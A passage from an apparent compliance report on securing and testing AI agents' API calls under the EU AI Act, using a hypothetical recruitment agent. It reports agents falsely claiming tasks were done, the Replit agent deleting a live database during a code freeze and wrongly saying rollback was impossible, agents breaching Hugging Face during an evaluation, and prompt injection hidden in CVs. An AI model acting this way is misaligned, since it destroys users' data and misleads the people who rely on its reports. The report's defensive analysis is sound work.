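records lost ≤ r × t

Under a rate limit of 200 records an hour, a thief with a stolen token could take 400 records in two hours and 57,600 in twelve days, so somebody needs to watch for alarms and be able to revoke the token quickly. The vendor should rehearse revocation, because it has to know which tokens exist, who can revoke each one and whether the agent fails safely without it.

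### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Its customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, an attacker used Drift's stolen OAuth tokens to export large volumes of data from these accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

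ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attacker took support cases and records on accounts, users and sales opportunities, and was looking in them for further credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. According to Wiz, the attacker also used stolen tokens on 9 August to access a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

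The attacker stole customers' data by calling Salesforce with Drift's tokens and did not have to trick the chat agent. The attack used no AI-specific weakness, and it would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same tokens. The binding text of Article 15(5) may not cover this kind of theft, which bypasses the agent.

Narrower scopes would have helped most. A website chat needs to create a sales contact and perhaps look one up, but it's hard to see why it would need to export a company's support cases. Salesforce could also have rejected the stolen tokens if customers had restricted their use to Drift's network addresses. Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference on their own, because the attacker had stolen refresh tokens too.

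Revocation worked but came late. Field Effect reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, twelve days after the theft began. An alert on unusually large exports might have shortened this delay considerably. Google advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, because cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable the keys that the attacker had already found in support cases.

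The recruitment agent's vendor would be in Salesloft's position, because it holds calendar and mail tokens for every employer that uses its agent. An employer can't see how the vendor stores these tokens, but it can grant them narrow scopes and keep passwords out of the records that the agent reads.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends emails for other companies' software. In September 2025 it warned about a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Someone else had published the package using Postmark's name, built trust over 15 versions, and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address.

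The change was a single line, according to Koi, the security company that investigated the package. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* explains that the package's author took Postmark's genuine code from GitHub, added the line, and published the result on npm. The copied emails could include password reset links and invoices.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September and reports 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, was published on 26 September. Koi writes of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails", but a download count doesn't show how many people used the malicious version or how many emails it copied.

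This attack also used no AI-specific weakness, since the package would have copied emails from any program that called it. The package added the extra recipient after the tool call was made, so the attack could succeed even if the model chose the right tool, recipient and text and a policy check correctly approved the call. An alert on changed descriptions would not have helped either if the package's author left the description unchanged.

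Even an outbound allow-list might have failed, because the package had to contact Postmark to send any email, and Postmark's own service presumably delivered the blind copies. The list would have had to cover recipients as well as network addresses. If the recruitment agent's mail provider had checked every recipient, including those blind-copied, against the vendor's approved list, it would have rejected the email.

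Pinning the package version would have been the simplest protection. A vendor that had pinned version 1.0.15 and checked the changes before updating would have had one new line to review. Checking the publisher would have worked even earlier, since Postmark's website could have shown that the company had no such package on npm.

The author deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove installed copies. The Stack reports that users still had to uninstall it and replace any credentials that might have leaked. An organisation without an inventory of its MCP servers might not have known it was affected. Koi's co-founder told ITPro that these servers typically aren't listed in inventories and don't go through the risk checks that companies apply to other suppliers.

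### Official guidance and where it conflicts

The guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate covers agent identity in more detail than the other official documents discussed here. CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). ENISA's July 2026 note is mainly about attackers who use AI to find software vulnerabilities faster. In it, ENISA tells defenders to secure "agentic endpoints" (the machines and browsers where agents run) but sets no rules for agents' identities or tokens.

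American standards are still at an early stage, and vendors can't yet build to a NIST standard for agent identity. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents authenticate. The same month, NIST proposed a related project on agent identity in a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Biometric Update describes the project's approach as adapting existing standards such as OAuth, so that each action can be traced to an agent and to the person who delegated the permission. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still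 describes the project as a potential one.

The agencies' advice on software updates differs. ENISA expects that critical service providers may have to install security fixes automatically, because attackers now exploit some flaws within minutes or hours and human approval takes too long. The Australian guidance says agents should use only approved, verified versions. ENISA also warns about attacks that arrive through trusted updates, as happened with postmark-mcp. For an agent's tools, a sensible compromise is to pin every version, review ordinary updates when time allows, and have someone on call to review and install urgent fixes the same day.

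The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", whereas the AI Act permits agents in recruitment, education and law enforcement if they meet the high-risk requirements. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't define low risk in the AI Act's terms. But ranking job applicants from their personal files is a sensitive task, so an employer that followed the advice literally would not use the recruitment agent, however well the vendor secured its tokens.

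## What if a call fails or the agent errs without an attacker?

Even with secure credentials and no attacker, an agent can send the same rejection twice, book an interview for the wrong time, or report an email as sent when it wasn't. Under the AI Act these failures are a matter of robustness (Article 15(4)), not cybersecurity. Most of the remedies are ordinary software engineering, but a model now decides what to do after a failure, and it may not detect that anything failed.

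| Fault | Example in the recruitment agent | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The mail provider doesn't answer | Only if the email didn't go out |
| Partial completion | Three of five invitations go out, then an error appears | Only for the missing two |
| Duplicate execution | A retry sends a second rejection | No, the retry causes it |
| Changed response format | The calendar company renames a field | No |
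| Stale data | A slot looks free, but someone has just booked it | Once the data are up to date |
| Invented argument | The model makes up an interviewer's address | Only if the model corrects it |
| False report | The agent announces five invitations after sending four | Nobody knows to retry |

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, similarly distinguishes faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout or a truncated response, from those it can't, such as a changed format or a suspended account.

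Errors are easier to handle when they come with a message. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. About 14,800 threads described failures, of which 70% were explicit errors and 18% were wrong or malformed results that arrived without an error. The real share of silent faults is probably higher, because people can only report what they notice.

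### How small error rates add up

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is:

P = pⁿ

Inviting five applicants could take 20 calls if, for each applicant, the agent reads a CV, looks up a record, finds a slot and sends an email. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one request in five contains an error. To reduce that to one in a hundred, each call would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

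In practice, the steps are not independent. An agent may detect and correct an early mistake, in which case the formula overstates the chance of failure. It may also build on the mistake, so that one wrong record causes errors in every later call.

Researchers measure repeatability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. For a whole benchmark:

pass^k = average over tasks of (success rate on the task)ᵏ

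*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^1 to measure capability and success in every run to measure reliability. Pass@k, which has a similar name, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That metric suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but not a vendor whose agent sends real emails.

The gap between completing a task sometimes and completing it every time can be large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks, including HR support, 20 times each and checked the final state of the databases. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it completed only 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time.

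Opus 5 completed some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. As a result, it completed a much higher share of tasks 20 times in a row than the roughly 0.03% expected if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. A vendor can find the reliable tasks by repeated testing and leave the others to people.

On average across the models in that test, about 80% of failures happened mainly because the agent didn't recover after a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the call had worked.

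*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Newer models were more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Many models were also sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different outcomes. A vendor that tests only one phrasing of each request would miss this sensitivity.

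### What happens when researchers break the tools

In fault-injection studies, researchers deliberately make tools fail and watch what the agent does. The results so far look contradictory. When Rabanser and colleagues injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as they did without faults. Iannillo and colleagues found that the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

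The type of fault probably explains much of the gap. In Iannillo and colleagues' test, 91% of the faults were permanent, so the tool kept failing however often the agent retried. They call this a stress profile, because public bug reports over-represent persistent problems. They also used two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which are weaker than the best models in the other study. Good agents therefore seem to cope with occasional tool failures but have much more trouble when a tool stays broken.

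Under faults, the larger of the two open models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The software framework around the model seemed to matter more, though the evidence is only suggestive. Over 90% of runs under faults still finished, so a vendor that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. In 6% of runs under faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with no evidence from tools, and it did so almost as often when the tools worked.

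### When a retry repeats the action

If the recruitment agent sends a rejection email and the call times out, the email may never have left, may have arrived with only the confirmation lost, or may still be on its way. The agent gets the same timeout error in all three cases.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in 25,930 simulated episodes. When only the confirmation was lost, the best models checked before retrying and repeated the action 0.5% of the time, while weaker models repeated it 18% of the time. When the request was still in progress, checking didn't help, because the best models found nothing and tried again, and both requests took effect in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the best models ended up with duplicates in 74% of episodes.

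A better model can't fully solve this. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. If the first request has failed, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. But if the first request is still in progress at that point, the agent has seen the same evidence and will also send another, which can create a duplicate.

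The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. When every simulated service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should therefore attach the key.

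*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. That would be risky for the recruitment agent. If the model words the email slightly differently on the second attempt, the content changes, the key changes with it, and the applicant gets two rejections. A key built from the decision avoids this:

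```
key = hash(vacancy, applicant, "rejection", decision_number)
```

This works only if the mail provider supports keys. If it doesn't, the vendor can check the sent mail before each retry, but a small risk of duplicates remains. For a rejection email, it would be better to mark the email as "unknown" and let a recruiter check later.

Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether an action was completed. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software at chosen moments and replayed its requests. With all safeguards on, none of 200 trials repeated an action, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler setups. But when Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the restarted software checks which actions the service has completed, all 100 crashes that followed a completed action left the outcome unclear.

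So the recruitment agent's software should write "about to reject applicant 4471" to a durable log before the call, record the result afterwards, and, after a restart, resolve any unfinished entries by checking with the mail provider. Xu's full setup ran at about a seventh of the speed of the least protected setup. That slowdown would hurt a payment processor but would hardly affect an agent that sends a few hundred emails a day.

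### False reports that a task is done

*HINTBench* (2026) gives an example of a false report in which an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that it sent the email. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer service runs. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. This may be because a simulated customer could check the result independently in the telecom tasks, but it is hard to be sure from only one such setting.

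A second model is a poor check on these claims. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had succeeded and scored their judgments on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 in any setup, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. For the recruitment agent, code can check more directly by comparing the agent's report with the mail log after every request.

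The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user reports described an agent misstating what it had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report such behaviour in their own models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, which matters if a vendor splits its agent into several.

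### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

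The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), a copy of The Register's coverage, quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack points out that Replit's quick start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on this feature.

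The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's account of its own behaviour can be as unreliable as its account of the rollback. The conditions that made the deletion possible are clearer. Development and live use shared one database, the agent could delete from it, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Agents have also taken unauthorised actions against outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

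Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), and announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases matters most, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Some risk remains because the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for approval, but a user who fails to confirm that a table was renamed can still lose its contents. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots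 that include connected databases.

The vendor of the recruitment agent can apply the same separation by testing new versions on invented applicants and keeping all credentials for the live mailbox out of the test environment.

### Containing a failure in the recruitment agent

Suppose 200 people have applied for a job, and the recruiter asks the agent to reject the 195 who are not on the shortlist. A mistake could affect many people within minutes.

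The agent should begin with a dry run, which produces the list of recipients and their messages without sending anything. Code can check that the list has 195 names and none from the shortlist, and the recruiter can confirm the whole batch once. The software then sends the emails in stages. It might send ten, compare them with the mail provider's records, and continue only if they match, so that a fault in the template would reach ten people instead of 195.

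Schema validation should cover API responses as well as requests. If the calendar company renames a field, code should reject the response before the model can guess the missing time. A schema won't catch a well-formed but wrong value, such as a time in the wrong time zone. Plausibility checks, like a rule that interviews must fall within office hours, can catch some of these errors.

If calls keep failing, a circuit breaker stops the agent from trying indefinitely:

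```
if 5 send_email calls in a row fail:
    block send_email for 10 minutes
    allow one test call
    if it succeeds: resume
    otherwise: stop and hand over to the recruiter
```

Rate limits serve a similar purpose when calls succeed but should not have been made. A limit of 200 emails per request would allow this batch but stop a loop that sent every rejection twice. A spending limit stops an agent that keeps calling a paid model without making progress.

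A compensating action can undo some steps, such as a calendar booking that code can cancel. A sent email can't be undone, and an apology only limits the damage, so steps like this should come last. If the vendor adds a tool for booking interview slots, the agent should book the slot before it emails the invitation. If the email fails, code can cancel the booking, and nobody outside the company has been misled.

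When the software can't resolve a problem, it should stop safely. For this agent, that means making no further changes, keeping every unprocessed applicant under consideration, and giving the recruiter a list of which emails were sent, which weren't and which are uncertain. The vendor also has to specify who receives the list, because a list sent at six in the morning is useless if nobody reads it before the interviews start.

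### Redundancy and feedback loops under Article 15(4)

These measures fit Article 15(4) well. The text on the European Commission's page lists technical redundancy as one way to make a system robust, and gives backups and "fail-safe plans" as examples. Redundancy is optional, but the same paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", so a vendor would struggle to justify leaving out a measure that is easy to add, such as a circuit breaker.

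Redundancy is safer for reading data than for taking actions. A second copy of the applicant database is useful during an outage. But if the software switches to a second mail provider after a timeout, the applicant may get two rejections, because an idempotency key prevents duplicates only within one provider. A second model is only a partial backup, since it may make the same mistake as the first.

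A simpler fallback may be better. Nolte and colleagues mention the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which suggest that an AI system could switch to fixed rules or to a human when something goes wrong. The recruitment agent could fall back on an ordinary booking form that candidates fill in themselves.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops), and to address any such loops with appropriate measures. The rule would apply if the vendor regularly retrained the agent's ranking on the employer's hiring records.

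Suppose 30% of applicants would do well at interview, whether or not they have had a career break. The agent invites 50 of 100 applicants without a break, but only 10 of 100 with one. The records will contain about 15 successes from the first group and 3 from the second. A model that learns from successes per applicant would rate applicants with a break only a fifth as likely to succeed, and would invite even fewer of them next time.

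Counting successes per interview removes this error, since the rate is 30% in both groups. But ten interviews provide little data, and none on how the other 90 people would have done. The vendor could have recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants without seeing the agent's ranking. It could also compare each retrained version with the old one before release.

An agent with a fixed model probably falls outside this rule, but it can harm applicants in the same way if it rereads its own past rankings. Labelling each record as the agent's output or a person's decision would let the vendor keep the agent's old rankings from influencing new ones.

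## How can a provider show that its agent complies?

The provider of a recruitment agent assesses the agent's compliance without an outside body. Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for most Annex III systems, including those for employment. The provider checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the agent after release. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the agent. A market surveillance authority might first read these documents after applicants' files have leaked, so the provider has to write them to convince a reader who is already suspicious.

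### From legal duties to test results

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the agent's life. For API calls, the provider can work out for each tool what happens if an attacker chooses the arguments, if the call fails, or if it runs twice. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the agent against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set before testing.

The threshold determines how many tests the vendor needs. If failures are independent, ruling out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes n tests without a failure, where:

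(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

To support a claim that fewer than one email in a thousand goes out twice, a provider needs about 3,000 test emails without a duplicate. This approach works for timeouts and similar faults if the tests resemble real use. Attacks are not a random sample, so for them the provider should instead report how many scenarios the testers tried, how many attempts they made at each, and what they knew about the defences.

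Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Several items concern API calls directly, including how the system interacts with outside software, which third-party tools the provider used, and what cybersecurity measures it took. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that the 2026 amendment simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, but Article 15 still applies to them in full.

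The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the agent reaches the market. Because an agent's tools can change every week, the provider should keep a dated copy for each version. Otherwise nobody could tell which permissions the agent had on the day of an incident.

### What the logs should record

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention API calls, but an agent affects people mainly through its calls, so logging only the conversation would be inadequate.

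OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, part of an open guide to AI security, recommends recording the agent's identity, each action and its target, the parameters, whether the policy allowed the call, and the outcome. Identifiers should connect entries across agents and sessions. One entry for the recruitment agent might be:

```
time        2028-01-17 09:12:07
agent       recruitment-agent 3.2, policy 14
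user        recruiter-17
task        invite shortlist, vacancy 88
call        send_email
arguments   to: applicant 4471, template: invitation, body: [hash]
decision    allowed by rule 4
outcome     accepted by mail provider, message 90213
```

The guide also recommends storing this log where the agent can't modify it and where tampering leaves traces. This would have helped with Ash, the agent that deleted its own memory and settings files for an impostor. Developers can also record the model's stated plan and compare it with the calls that followed. But the OWASP AI Exchange warns that a model's written reasoning is only output and may not match its internal computation, so the calls are better evidence.

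Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short to trace a poisoned memory back to its source, but the logs contain personal data, so a provider needs a good reason under data protection law to keep them longer. Storing a hash of each email instead of its text leaves less personal data in the logs, and still lets an investigator check whether a given copy is the one the agent sent.

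### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. For API calls, useful data include blocked calls, changed tool descriptions, and differences between the agent's reports and the mail log. A sudden rise in blocked calls could mean that someone is attacking the agent, or that a new model version handles a tool badly. The employer holds much of this data, so the vendor's contract with the employer should state what the employer will share.

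Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But it will want to revoke tokens and disable tools at once to stop a leak, so its software should be able to save the current configuration, tool descriptions and logs within seconds, before anyone changes them.

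### Which standards a vendor can rely on

A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. In its standardisation request for the AI Act, the European Commission explains that once such a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still prove otherwise. Without such a standard, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail how it meets the requirements.

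EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, doesn't cover Article 15. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October, after a Commission decision cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 requires. It can help a provider decide who approves a new tool, but not assess whether the tool is secure.

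| Subject | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| AI-specific cybersecurity (Article 15(5)) | prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Robustness (Article 15(4)) | No clear successor to the earlier draft | Nothing to rely on yet |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft when last listed in July |
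| General security of AI systems | ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, but gives no presumption under the AI Act |

It is unclear which draft now covers robustness. Nannini and colleagues, working from drafts of January 2026, placed it in prEN 18229-2 together with accuracy. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the three parts of prEN 18229 as logging, transparency and human oversight. The data sheet names 17 of the 35 European drafts under development, and none of those 17 is about robustness. It also lists ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. That series concerns the model, so it would be of little help with failed or repeated calls, such as one that sends a rejection email twice. The vendor has to rely on its own tests for those.

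### How prEN 18282 is organised

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the most relevant draft for attacks on agents because its stated aim is to support Article 15(5). Its enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists 6 July as the closing date in its entry for the draft, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026).

A published standard gives the vendor a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite prEN 18282 in April 2027, well before the high-risk rules start in December, but a delay or a negative assessment could use up that margin.

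The draft arranges a provider's work as a chain. For the recruitment agent, it might look like this:

1. *Circumstances* (clause 6): the agent ranks applicants, reads documents written by strangers and can send email.
2. *Vulnerabilities* (clause 7): the model can't reliably separate instructions from data.
3. *Threats* (clause 8): an applicant hides an instruction in a CV.
4. *Risks* (clause 9): other applicants' details could leak, with a certain likelihood and severity.
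5. *Measures* (clause 10): the vendor chooses defences for the risks it can't accept.

Clause 11 then covers testing, and clause 12 covers documentation. This sequence is useful even before the standard is final, because it requires each defence to address a specific risk. A vendor that bought a prompt injection filter because its competitors had one would struggle to complete the earlier steps.

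Clause 10 has sections on five classes of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Each section contains the same five kinds of measure:

| Measure | Example for an instruction hidden in a CV |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Give the main model extracted fields instead of the CV's text |
| Detect | Compare the agent's report with the mail log |
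| Respond | Suspend `send_email` and set the CV aside |
| Resolve | Correct the extraction step and test it again |
| Control | Block any email whose recipient may not read its contents |

"Control" is the most important of these for API calls. CEN-CENELEC defines it as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack. Checks in ordinary code fit this definition well.

Nannini and colleagues explain that they inferred their expectations on privileges from the Act's requirements rather than taking them from the drafts' wording, so the draft may not contain a rule on least privilege. A vendor should therefore base its permission limits on Article 15 itself.

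Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative AI models, including language models. It is the natural place for prompt injection, which the draft defines in both direct and indirect forms. But the clause has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure, and it is about a page long, while most of the five attack classes get two or three pages.

The testing clause covers when to test during the system's life, which types of test to use and what counts as a pass. The types include tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, and "composite and red-team testing". Composite tests could catch leaks that appear only when `read_cv` and `send_email` are used together. The draft also has a section on what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption can change the result greatly, as tests of the PIGuard filter showed. The vendor should include adaptive attacks in its tests, whatever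 the final text requires.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft can also apply to systems that are not high-risk, so the vendor of the meeting-notes agent could follow it voluntarily.

Outsiders have seen little of this process. A vendor has to buy the draft to see how strict its clauses are, because the free sample ends partway through the definitions. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

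### Security that the draft excludes

prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it omits most of the protections for tokens, scopes and software packages. A vendor could follow the draft fully and still be exposed to attacks like the Salesloft Drift theft and the postmark-mcp backdoor. The vendor would also get no presumption of conformity for that part of its security.

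ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, covers more of this subject in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. The standard sets out 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life. The principles include tracking assets, securing the infrastructure and supply chain, documenting prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. An earlier specification with the same title expanded the 13 principles into 72 trackable items, according to ETSI (2025), and a companion document explains how to assess a system against the standard. The standard is a sensible checklist for the recruitment agent's vendor, and following it would be good evidence of care.

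### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act offers another route. Its Article 12 sets three conditions for a high-risk AI system to count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15:

- the product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II;
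- the declaration of conformity under that law shows that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires.

This route suits API connections better than prEN 18282 does. Part I requires manufacturers to protect against unauthorised access and limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces. But the third condition still requires the vendor to deal with hidden instructions. The route also doesn't cover robustness, so the vendor needs separate evidence that the agent can handle failed calls.

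Providers of many agents can't use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products with digital elements. If the employer only opens the recruitment agent in a browser, the agent is generally a service outside that law. If the employer installs the vendor's application, the law covers the application and any remote processing by the vendor that the application needs to work.

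The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. The AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start nine days earlier, so a vendor that sells its agent in those nine days can't formally rely on this route.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 more. According to Nannini and colleagues, these cover product categories such as operating systems, browsers, firewalls and routers. A recruitment agent fits none of those examples, so its vendor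 would probably have to use more general standards or its own evidence.

### When does a new tool require a new assessment?

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Because the definition in Article 3(23) covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, the vendor can avoid many new assessments by planning changes in advance. The plan needs to be specific enough to assess. For example, it could allow additional calendar services if each one returns only free times, is accessed with a read-only token and passes specified tests, whereas "we may add further tools" would be too vague.

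| Change to the recruitment agent | Probably substantial? |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates its code after the calendar company renames a field | No |
| The vendor adds a second calendar service as planned | No |
| The vendor installs a new model version | Not if it planned the update and the agent passes the planned tests |
| The vendor lets the agent book slots as well as read them | Yes, if unplanned and the new permission affects compliance |
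| The vendor adds a background-check service that influences rankings | Yes, if unplanned |

The definition is still unclear in places. On a literal reading, a stricter email check "affects" compliance even though the effect is an improvement. The wording therefore doesn't exclude making a vendor repeat the whole assessment for closing a security gap, though that would be odd.

A third party's change to its API is a harder case. The recruitment agent's code and model stay the same, so arguably nobody has changed the AI system. Article 25 supports this reading. Under it, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and it would make little sense for the calendar company to take over responsibility for a recruitment agent because it renamed a field.

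A changed tool description is a closer case, because the model reads the description before choosing a call, much as it reads the agent's instructions. If the vendor accepts the new text and the agent then behaves differently, an authority could reasonably treat that as a change to the system. If the vendor pins the description with a hash, it can decide whether to accept new text and test it first.

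Even if an outside change isn't a substantial modification, the vendor still has to meet Article 15.

### Can an agent that changes over time comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift, a gradual change in how an agent acts, "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". The recruitment agent might drift because it rereads its own notes, or because the company that hosts the model has updated it without changing the model's name.

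This conclusion has a good case behind it. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and Article 12 requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications. If the vendor can't tell what has changed or when, it can't show either that the agent still performs as tested or that it doesn't need a new assessment.

Changing behaviour doesn't by itself rule out compliance, because the Act allows for systems that change. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that adapt after deployment, and Article 43(4) permits changes in a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance.

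Traceability is also a matter of degree, since Article 12 requires a level appropriate to the system's purpose. The vendor can record the model version, the tool descriptions, the agent's memory and every call without being able to explain why the model ranked one applicant above another. If the Act required a full explanation of each choice, hardly any system built on a language model could comply.

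Limits enforced in ordinary code weaken the argument further. If code prevents the agent from sending one applicant's data to another, drift in the model can't cause that leak. But such limits don't stop the agent from gradually ranking older applicants lower, since the code would permit every resulting call.

Nannini and colleagues are probably right about agents whose drift is untraceable, but a vendor can usually avoid building one. It can pin the model version where the host allows this, record what the agent writes to memory, and run the same set of test applications every day. The daily test would show roughly when a change began, though not its cause, and the vendor could suspend ranking while it investigates.

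### Will the standards miss the risks of agents?

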